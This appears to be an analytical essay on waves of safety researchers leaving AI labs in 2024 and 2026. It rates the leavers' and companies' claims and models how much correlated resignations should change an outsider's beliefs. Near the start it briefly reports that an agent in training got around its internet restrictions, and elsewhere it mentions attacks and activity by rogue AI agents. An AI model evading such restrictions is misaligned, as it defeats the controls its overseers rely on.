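Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, paused the kinds of training it considered riskier. These pauses count against the claim that a lab in a race would never stop for safety, but they were short. Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the most capable model it had released. In late September it paused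 again after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India.

The companies' own reassurances have held up unevenly. Nolan notes that executives at both labs have argued that safety and capability don't conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Even if that is true on average, a single failure among 700 agents can be enough to cause harm. The executives also concede that when a stronger model goes wrong, the consequences can be worse.

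### Claims that failed or proved only partly right

Coxon's denial on Fox News that he had worked with third parties is the only claim here that clearly did not hold up, because his later account contradicts it.

The main claim in Coxon's thread about his colleagues held up much better. Hubinger and Marks publicly confirmed that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. His claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private remains unsettled. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale is some evidence against a strong version of this claim, since NDTV reports that 94 of its 335 pages were warnings, including that AI could threaten humanity's existence. But lawyers make sure that a prospectus lists every conceivable danger, and it doesn't show how executives talk in interviews.

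The 2024 letter's central complaint was that confidentiality agreements silenced AI workers. In a reply quoted by thezvi, Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, said that researchers had always been free to worry about AI in public, with lab leaders' support, and that the one red line was sharing confidential information. He called the letter's proposal to protect some disclosures of confidential material "obviously crazy", because it would let safety staff decide what to reveal.

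Achiam was largely right about warnings in general, as more than 1,300 lab employees showed by signing the July 2026 letter. But he overlooked criticism of the company itself. OpenAI's exit agreements had forbidden it, though they let departing employees say that AI might destroy the world. The letter's complaint is partly confirmed. Nanda, who signed it, said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer but wanted to have the right to warn if he ever did.

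Kokotajlo also claimed in 2024 that OpenAI had never shifted its effort towards safety and that "People started resigning when they realized this." He told the New York Times that he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had claimed to agree but changed little. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, among them the co-founder John Schulman. His claim is only partly confirmed, because this shows that people kept leaving but not why.

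Turner's claim that Google's Pentagon contract lacks binding limits is partly confirmed, because Google's reply describes what the company opposes but not what the contract forbids. Google could settle the question by publishing the contract.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company in March 2025 of rewriting its history. In 2019 OpenAI had held back GPT-2, an early language model, because of "concerns about malicious applications". It released a partial version and then, months later, the whole model. In 2025 the company largely sided with the critics who had called its caution excessive. Nobody disputes the order of events, but Brundage and OpenAI disagree about whether the caution was a mistake, which remains an open question of judgement.

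### The tally

| Leaver | Claim | Kind | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | His team struggled for compute | Fact | Confirmed | Kahn, thezvi |
| Leike | Safety took a back seat to products | Judgement | Partly confirmed | Piedmont Exedra, Tech Brew |
| Kokotajlo | Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing without proper checks | Fact, second-hand | Confirmed | Madhyamam |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI's exit paperwork threatened his equity | Fact | Confirmed | Documents published by Vox |
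| Kokotajlo | Colleagues left because OpenAI didn't turn to safety | Fact | Partly confirmed | Fortune |
| Signatories of the 2024 letter | Confidentiality agreements blocked concerns | Fact | Partly confirmed | thezvi |
| Saunders | OpenAI's culture made thorough testing difficult | Judgement | Partly confirmed | Sun Journal |
| Saunders | Engineers could have stolen its best models | Fact | Open | One related account, from Aschenbrenner |
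| Amodei | Altman denied that a contract provision existed | Fact | Open | thezvi |
| Brundage | OpenAI rewrote its safety history | Judgement | Open | Fortune |
| Turner | Google's Pentagon deal lacked binding limits | Fact | Partly confirmed | NDTV |
| Coxon | AI's builders believe it could kill everyone | Fact | Confirmed | Nolan |
| Coxon | Executives sound calmer in public | Fact | Open | NDTV |
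| Coxon | He worked with no third parties | Fact | Contradicted | His own later account |
| Sharma | Staff face pressure to set values aside | Judgement | Open | Too vague |
| Hitzig | Later ads will break OpenAI's rules | Forecast | Open | Too early |
| Kokotajlo | Even chance of AGI by 2027 | Forecast | Open | Too early |
| Coxon | AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 | Forecast | Open | Too early |
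| Signatories of the 2024 letter | Labs could lose control of AI, perhaps fatally | Forecast | Partly confirmed | NDTV |

Of the 19 claims, four are confirmed, six partly confirmed, one contradicted and eight open. Ten of the 11 claims with a result held up, though six of those did so only in part. The share of all 19 that hold up at least in part could range from 53%, if every open claim fails, to 95%, if none do.

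The sample isn't representative. Three of the four confirmed claims come from two people who left OpenAI within weeks of each other, and the fourth is about what AI researchers believe, which has little bearing on a lab's conduct. Reporters are also more likely to write about claims they can confirm than ones that lead nowhere. If they check ten claims, confirm five, and publish all five confirmations but only one of the failures, readers will see five out of six claims hold up. Leavers who expect colleagues to read their accusations will also usually leave out anything those colleagues could easily disprove, so the claims they publish should be more accurate than average.

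Wiblin calls the record of insiders, journalists and advocates who put pressure on AI companies "pretty remarkable" for the effort involved. He is mostly counting whether the pressure changed what companies did, which can happen even when the accusation is exaggerated. This section covers whether the claims were accurate.

Even so, it is fairly clear that leavers' claims held up best when they described something a particular group of colleagues had also seen, such as a refused request for chips or the terms of a contract. Outsiders should give such claims considerable weight even before anyone has confirmed them. Nothing in the record yet shows that leavers are good at predicting dates.

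The companies' statements deserve the same scrutiny.

| Company | Statement | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | The Superalignment effort would get 20% of its compute over four years | Contradicted on all but the most generous reading |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Its tests in India did not use GPT-4 | Contradicted, by Microsoft |
| OpenAI, 2024 | It had never cancelled anyone's vested equity | Open, though no counterexample has emerged |
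| OpenAI, 2024 | Its safety testers had executives' full support | Open |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Some exit agreements were "unclear" about secrecy | Contradicted for at least one agreement |
| OpenAI, 2026 | It did not reserve better chips for profitable work | Open |

The companies' checkable claims held up worse than the leavers', although the list of them is even shorter and just as selectively chosen. The companies most often replied without addressing the accusation, as when OpenAI thanked Leike. This is weak evidence either way, because a company with nothing to hide may also prefer not to argue with a former employee. Only Microsoft flatly denied a leaver's factual claim, and it later retracted the denial.

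## How much a wave of exits should change an outsider's mind

A wave is several exits from one lab, or from several labs, within a few weeks or months. Leike and Kokotajlo, who made three of the four claims that later evidence confirmed, left OpenAI within weeks of each other, and several colleagues left the same year. In the second half of 2026, researchers resigned from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI in quick succession. If ten people in a wave leave for the same reason and on the same evidence, an outsider may learn little more from all ten than from one.

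### Why researchers leave at the same time

One event can lead many people to resign. Turner, Kirsch and Liguori all resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work after the company's deal with the Pentagon. All three objected to the same decision, which newspapers had already covered in April 2026.

Colleagues also share private information. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees. One of them, Coxon, said he became frightened when he saw what the next models were expected to do. Others who worked on those models presumably saw similar projections. If five of them had resigned, an outsider would have had five reports of one forecast. The reports would be evidence that the forecast existed and was alarming, but not that it was right.

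Researchers sometimes follow a leader out of a lab. When John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two colleagues from his protein-folding project, AlphaFold, soon followed. None of these moves came with a safety complaint. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tom Hurd, founder of the data company Zeki, who said that researchers who start their own companies end up "bringing some of their friends with them". *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (Axios, 2026) also notes that one major departure can lead to more. Safety researchers probably follow respected colleagues too, so a cluster of exits after a team's leader resigns is partly to be expected on any team.

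Colleagues who haven't left can also influence people to leave. *Turnover Contagion* (Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) examined 45 branches of a regional bank and 1,038 departments of a hospitality company. Employees were more likely to quit if their co-workers were looking for other jobs or had few ties to their current ones, even after the researchers accounted for the employees' own circumstances. AI researchers differ from bank and hotel staff in many ways, but members of small research teams who talk all day seem at least as likely to influence each other.

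Vesting dates produce clusters of resignations even when researchers don't influence one another. On 26 October, Anthropic filed the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its share sale, and it listed in November. If twenty Anthropic researchers leave in the month after staff can first sell their shares, an outsider should expect many of them to have been waiting for that date.

Publicity affects when people speak about leaving more than when they decide to leave. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention after Coxon's post, and say the heads of AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. A researcher who had resigned quietly in August had much more reason to write about it in mid-September. Chughtai had already left Google DeepMind when he published his warning, the week after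 Coxon's. To judge whether one person copied another, an outsider needs to know when each of them decided to leave, and the date of a post doesn't show that.

### When later leavers copy earlier ones

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how sensible people can end up copying each other and ignoring what they know. This copying, called an informational cascade, starts when the decisions a person has observed outweigh any evidence of their own.

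Suppose ten researchers at a lab decide in turn whether to resign. Each has seen one private piece of evidence, which has a 2/3 chance of being worrying if the lab has a serious problem and a 1/3 chance if the lab is sound. Worrying evidence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, and reassuring evidence 1/2. Each researcher can also see who resigned before them, but not what those people saw. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a serious problem, and resigns if the evidence as a whole raises that estimate. If the evidence balances exactly, they go by their own piece.

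| Researcher, if everyone before them has left | Belief and decision if own evidence is worrying | Belief and decision if own evidence is reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, leaves | 11%, stays |
| 2 | 50%, leaves | 20%, stays |
| 3 | 67%, leaves | 33%, leaves |
| 4 to 10 | 67%, leaves | 33%, leaves |

The third researcher leaves regardless of what they have seen, so nobody learns anything from that decision. The same is true of the other seven. An outsider who watches all ten leave has therefore learned only what the first two saw. That evidence multiplies the odds that the lab is unsound by 4, which raises the outsider's belief from 20% to 50%. Even if the lab is sound, there is a one-in-nine chance that the first two researchers both see something worrying and all ten leave.

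Cascades can also keep people at a lab. If the first two researchers see reassuring evidence and stay, the third will stay even after seeing something worrying. In the same way, employees who notice that respected senior colleagues haven't left may talk themselves out of a justified concern.

Researchers give up a lot by resigning, so they probably copy each other less readily than the people in this example. They can also ask a departing colleague what happened. A cascade depends on people seeing decisions without the reasons behind them, so it doesn't form if each leaver publishes their evidence. Even when the reasons are public, though, someone else's judgement may be a weak basis for a researcher's own decision. Coxon told an audience at Stanford in November that he was not sure he had been right to leave and might go back to an AI lab, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

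### Counting correlated exits

Statisticians describe how far observations overlap with a correlation, r. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The effective number of signals is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of observations. For ten unrelated exits the formula gives 10, and for ten identical ones it gives 1.

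The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of n independent measurements, each with variance v, has variance v/n. If every pair of measurements has correlation r, the variance rises to v × (1 + (n − 1) × r)/n, the same as for n/(1 + (n − 1) × r) independent measurements.

This gives an exact answer only for signals that are normally distributed (on a bell curve) and all equally correlated. Resignations meet neither condition, because a person either leaves or doesn't, and two friends on one team have more in common than two strangers at different labs. The results are rough, but much closer to the truth than they would be if every exit were treated as independent.

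Suppose ten researchers leave a lab, each exit has a likelihood ratio of 2, and an outsider starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the lab has a serious problem. If the exits are independent, the odds are multiplied by 2 ten times, a factor of 1,024, and become 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. If the correlation between exits, r, is 0.5, the ten exits count as only 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent signals. The factor is then 2 to the power of 1.8, or about 3.5, and the probability rises from 20% to only 47%.

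| Correlation between exits | Effective number of signals | Factor | Belief in a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,024 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 38 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 47% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 37% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 33% |

Even a slight correlation between the researchers' decisions removes much of the information. At a correlation of 0.1, which would mean that the ten researchers had decided almost separately, their exits carry about as much information as five independent ones. The effective number of exits also can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5 that limit is 2, so a hundred exits would be worth hardly more than ten.

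### The limit set by a single trigger

When one event causes every exit in a wave, the exits may be no stronger evidence than the event itself. Suppose a lab abruptly breaks up its safety team, and ten researchers resign because of it. Suppose a lab with a serious problem would break up its team with probability 0.5, and a sound lab, perhaps for efficiency, with probability 0.2. If researchers would respond the same way at both kinds of lab, an outsider learns from the exits only that the break-up happened. Whether ten people leave or fifty, the wave can then multiply the odds of a serious problem by at most 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, which would raise a belief of 20% to 38%.

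The limit is fairly robust. Suppose that without the break-up, a wave would still happen 10% of the time at a lab with a problem and 1% of the time at a sound one. The chance of a wave is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 at the lab with a problem and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208 at the sound one, so the factor rises only from 2.5 to about 2.6.

If the lab announced the break-up itself, outsiders should already have reached 38% that day. Anyone who updates again on the wave of exits counts the same evidence twice.

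Insiders may respond differently at the two kinds of lab, however, because they know why the lab broke up the team. If ten people resign after a break-up 60% of the time at a lab with a problem and 30% of the time at a sound one, the wave multiplies the odds of a problem by a further factor of 2, and the outsider's belief rises to 56%. An outsider should therefore ask whether people would have left a well-run lab after the same event. Many probably would have left if the event was a contract with an army.

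### Team size and ordinary turnover

The factor of 1,024 also leaves out the researchers who stayed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of safety researchers leave a sound lab each year and 20% leave a lab with a serious problem. How much ten exits should change an outsider's mind then depends heavily on the size of the team.

| Safety researchers at the start of the year | Number who left | Factor, if they decided independently | Belief, starting from 20% |
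|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 315 | 99% |
| 50 | 10 | 9 | 70% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.03 | Under 1% |

Ten departures from a team of 100 are what a sound lab should expect, so they are evidence in the lab's favor. Bayes factors that assume researchers decide independently are too extreme, because their decisions are related.

Labs don't publish these figures, but two companies have estimated turnover across whole labs. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to find how many employees were still at a company two years after joining. The table's middle column shows its results converted to yearly rates. The last column comes from Zeki, which used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies.

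| Company | Stayed two years, from SignalFire | Implied yearly departures | Hires per departure, from Nolan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 in 2025 |

The SignalFire figures are old for such a fast-moving industry, and they come from profiles that people write themselves and may not update. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software jobs, still relied on them in 2026. For comparison, SignalFire (2026) put attrition among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%.

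Zeki's ratio is newer but easy to misread, because it depends on growth as well as departures. Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 10. One doubles in size, so it hires 110 people and has a ratio of 11. The other grows by 10%, so it hires 20 and has a ratio of 2, even though its staff are no more likely to leave. Google DeepMind's ratio is low partly because it has been growing much more slowly than its rivals, although its ratio was about 12 in 2023.

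A rough calculation can remove the effect of growth. Nolan reports that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year. A group that grows from 100 to 252 in a year, with 22 hires for each departure, hires about 159 people and loses 7, or 4% of its average size. For OpenAI's group, which has grown by 97% a year, the same calculation gives 21 departures, or 14% of its average size. These estimates could easily be off by a few percentage points because they combine growth rates measured since 2022 with ratios for 2025. Both methods suggest that people leave OpenAI more often than Anthropic, and Zarkesh, who had no reason to flatter Anthropic, also wrote that "not many people leave" it.

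Few departures are public warnings. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue figures that imply a staff of at least 5,000. At these attrition rates of 4% to 11% a year, roughly 100 to 275 people would have left Anthropic in the second half of 2026. Three who spoke publicly about safety would be 1% to 3% of them.

Where people go also matters. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to Zeki. Whatever they disliked about DeepMind, most were evidently willing to help another company build advanced AI. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. This is mild evidence that they preferred Anthropic, but Anthropic was also newer and its shares were rising faster.

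A number of exits that looks alarming may be ordinary when compared with normal turnover. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the 2021 AlphaFold2 paper had left DeepMind by August 2026. If 78% of staff remain after two years, about 54% should remain after five at the same rate, so about 13 of the 29 would be expected to have left.

### Which exits add the most

At a correlation of 0.5, an eleventh exit from the same group raises the effective number of signals from 1.82 to 1.83, which increases the odds by about 1%. An exit independent of the other ten adds a whole signal and doubles the odds, raising the outsider's belief from 47% to 64%. So one exit from an unexpected part of the company can matter more than many further exits from the group the first ten left.

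An exit is less correlated with the others if the person worked on a different team or at a different lab, decided before the others announced anything, and was not part of their social circle. Coxon's and Kokotajlo's warnings are not independent in this sense, since the two had met before Coxon resigned and Kokotajlo had encouraged him. Departures in different years are also less correlated, because no single event can explain them all. By Huxiu's account, the eight people in New York Magazine's article left at different times over different issues, including military contracts and the fear of losing control of AI. One thought research on unemployment would go better outside a company. Most had known that AI was risky when they joined, and later lost trust in the people running the labs. This pattern is more informative than eight resignations in one month would be. But the magazine chose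 whom to interview, and it had a reason to leave out former employees who still trusted their old managers, since their accounts would have been less interesting to readers.

Overlap among leavers matters less when they report facts than when they offer opinions. Ten friends who think a lab is reckless may have formed that opinion together. But if all ten were in the same meeting and each remembers a manager cancelling a safety test, they are ten witnesses to one event. They could still have agreed on a story, so a document or a witness who dislikes them would help more than an eleventh friend. An outsider should therefore look for variety among people who offer opinions and direct knowledge among people who report events.

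### OpenAI in 2024

At least five people who worked on safety or policy left OpenAI in the first half of 2024: Saunders, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Sutskever and Leike. They had a lot in common. Three of them worked on the Superalignment project, and all five were at the company when the board tried to remove Altman.

Not all of them followed Leike, though, since Krueger, Saunders and Kokotajlo had resigned before him. Kokotajlo told Fortune that August that people had given up individually, without coordinating. If he is right, they were not copying each other, but they could still have been reacting to the same events.

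He also estimated that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on artificial general intelligence safety, and that about 16 were left. At OpenAI's normal rate of departures, a group of 30 would lose about three people in six months. Losing 14 in roughly that time is far more than chance would explain, so something specific must have driven them out. The estimate comes from a critic of the company, but Fortune's list of named departures makes a large loss believable.

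The number of exits does not show why people left. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May, and people often leave after losing their team, whether or not their employer has done anything wrong. If that team's decline caused all the exits, the limit for a single trigger applies, and on the invented probabilities used earlier, an outsider's belief should not have risen above 38%, even after the fourteenth departure.

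People outside the lab learned more from what the departing researchers reported than from how many left. Outsiders could read the exit agreement that Vox published. After Leike complained about computing power, reporters had a specific question to ask the rest of the team, including those who had stayed.

### July to December 2026

At least nine people who had left frontier labs publicly gave warnings or reasons for leaving in these six months. The count includes Turner because he published his reasons in July, though he left in June.

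| Main complaint | Who | Lab | What outsiders already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's military work | Turner, Kirsch, Liguori | Google DeepMind | The Pentagon deal, reported in April |
| The pace or carelessness of AI development | Benton, Coxon | Anthropic | Attacks by AI agents, disclosed in July |
| The pace or carelessness of AI development | Chughtai, O'Callahan | Google DeepMind | The same |
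| The pace or carelessness of AI development | Robinson | OpenAI | The same |
| Anthropic's own strategy | Zarkesh | Anthropic | Its removal of the pledge to pause |

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's product releases, announced his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken* quotes him as agreeing with "other recently departed staff" that companies were not being careful enough. He thought the attack on Hugging Face was "typical of the industry", and wanted labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error.

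Robinson's exit overlaps with the others, since he had read the earlier warnings and cited a widely known attack that Chughtai also cited. But he adds more than another alignment researcher from DeepMind would have, because OpenAI had no other public exit in these months and his job there was to describe its safety work to the public. He would probably have known if a report had left out something important. His published complaint, however, is about culture and pace, and he does not seem to have accused OpenAI of issuing a false report.

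His view that the attack was typical has some independent support, since OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about activity by rogue agents. In the company's defence, a spokesperson said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. There is evidence for this too, as OpenAI had scrapped the release of a new model that week after its researchers raised concerns.

Counting only public resignations would understate the changes at OpenAI. Arab48's *مسؤول تقارير السلامة يغادر "أوبن إيه آي" ويحذر من "ثقافة معتلة"* (2026) notes that Robinson, the lead author of OpenAI's safety reports, left days after the company dismissed three researchers and months after Johannes Heidecke, the head of its safety systems, resigned. The three researchers did not choose to leave, and Heidecke may have had private reasons. But the safety group will be less able to do its work without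 these five people, whatever the reasons they left.

The nine exits provide about as much evidence as two independent exits would for the claim that frontier labs in general are not careful enough. If exits within each of the three groups of complaints have a correlation of 0.8, because they share a cause, and exits in different groups have a correlation of 0.2, a version of the formula that allows for unequal correlations gives 2.3 effective signals. If each exit has a likelihood ratio between 1.3 and 2, an outsider who starts at 20% should end up between 31% and 55%.

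The wave is less useful for comparing the labs, because exits rose at several of them after the same public events. The next table treats each lab's exits separately, along with those of 2024. It starts from 20% in every case to treat the labs equally. The low estimate uses a likelihood ratio of 1.2, close to what studies of company directors suggest, and a correlation of 0.8. The high estimate uses a ratio of 2 and a correlation of 0.4.

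| Wave | Public exits | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first half of 2024 | 5 | 24% | 49% |
| Google DeepMind, July to December 2026 | 5 | 24% | 49% |
| Anthropic, July to December 2026 | 3 | 24% | 44% |
| OpenAI, July to December 2026 | 1 | 23% | 33% |

The ranges overlap so much that the number of exits gives almost no reason to rank one lab above another. Exit counts are also hard to compare because OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how many safety researchers they employ, how their shares vest and how freely their staff feel they can talk.

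The statements of people who left separate the labs a little better. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, which should move Anthropic towards the lower end of its range. Turner's account of broken assurances and the lifetime ban on criticism that Kirsch published move Google DeepMind towards the upper end. For OpenAI, the dismissals matter more than Robinson's exit, but an outsider can't judge the dismissals without seeing the company's evidence.

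Hubinger and Marks stayed at Anthropic but publicly backed Coxon's warning, and Nolan treated this as a difference from earlier exits. Their support strengthens the general warning but weakens the inference that Coxon had discovered something about Anthropic in particular, because people who shared his fears and knew more than he did about its safety work chose to remain.

### Which assumption matters most

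The ten exits gave an updated belief of 47%, assuming a starting belief of 20%, a likelihood ratio of 2 and a correlation of 0.5. Each row of the next table changes only one assumption.

| Assumption | Range | Belief after the wave |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between exits | 0.9 down to 0.1 | 35% to 91% |
| Starting belief | 10% to 40% | 28% to 70% |
| Likelihood ratio of each exit | 1.3 to 3 | 29% to 65% |
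| Number of exits | 5 to 20 | 44% to 48% |

The correlation between the leavers' decisions affects the answer most. Nobody has measured it for AI researchers, so a wide range of estimates is reasonable, and people who disagree about a wave are often disagreeing about this number without saying so. Someone who thinks the leavers are one group of friends will barely react to a wave that looks damning to someone who thinks they decided separately. The number of exits, which headlines usually report, hardly matters once the correlation reaches 0.5.

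### What to look for next

A job applicant can ask the lab how many people were on the team two years ago, how many have left and where they went. A manager who knows the team should be able to answer within a day. The applicant should also talk to two people who left the team and one who stayed, chosen without the recruiter's help. If the two who left give similar accounts, the applicant can ask whether they are friends, and whether both saw the event or one heard about it from the other. An applicant does not need proof of misconduct to turn down a job. A rise from 20% to 40% in its estimated likelihood may be enough for someone with other good offers, while someone who would be hard to replace on a safety team might reasonably join anyway.

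Journalists are well placed to count the researchers who stayed as well as those who left. Zeki could measure the losses from AlphaFold because the scientists had put their names on a paper. Safety researchers also publish, so a reporter could take an author list from 2024 and find out how many of 50 authors remain, moved to a rival or left the industry, and how many will say why. The reporter should also ask every leaver when they decided to go, whom they consulted, and what they would have done if nobody else had left. The most valuable interview is probably with someone from a team that has lost nobody, or with a former employee who has no contact with the people already in the news. Sky News Arabia reports that Turner and Robinson appeared in the same episode of an Australian television programme. Viewers heard two witnesses, but a producer had chosen both because they were already known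 as critics.

A regulator can require records that nobody else can see. The most useful would be a monthly count of safety staff by team from every lab, in the same format, including new hires, transfers, resignations and dismissals. Regulators could then compare a lab's departures with its own earlier figures and with those of other labs in the same month. A rise at every lab suggests a common cause, such as the attack on Hugging Face or a change in the share market. If departures rise at only one lab, the regulator should ask for that lab's internal safety complaints and exit contracts, and for any safety tests that it shortened or cancelled. When departures start before any public event that could explain them, the records from the preceding few months are the best place to begin.
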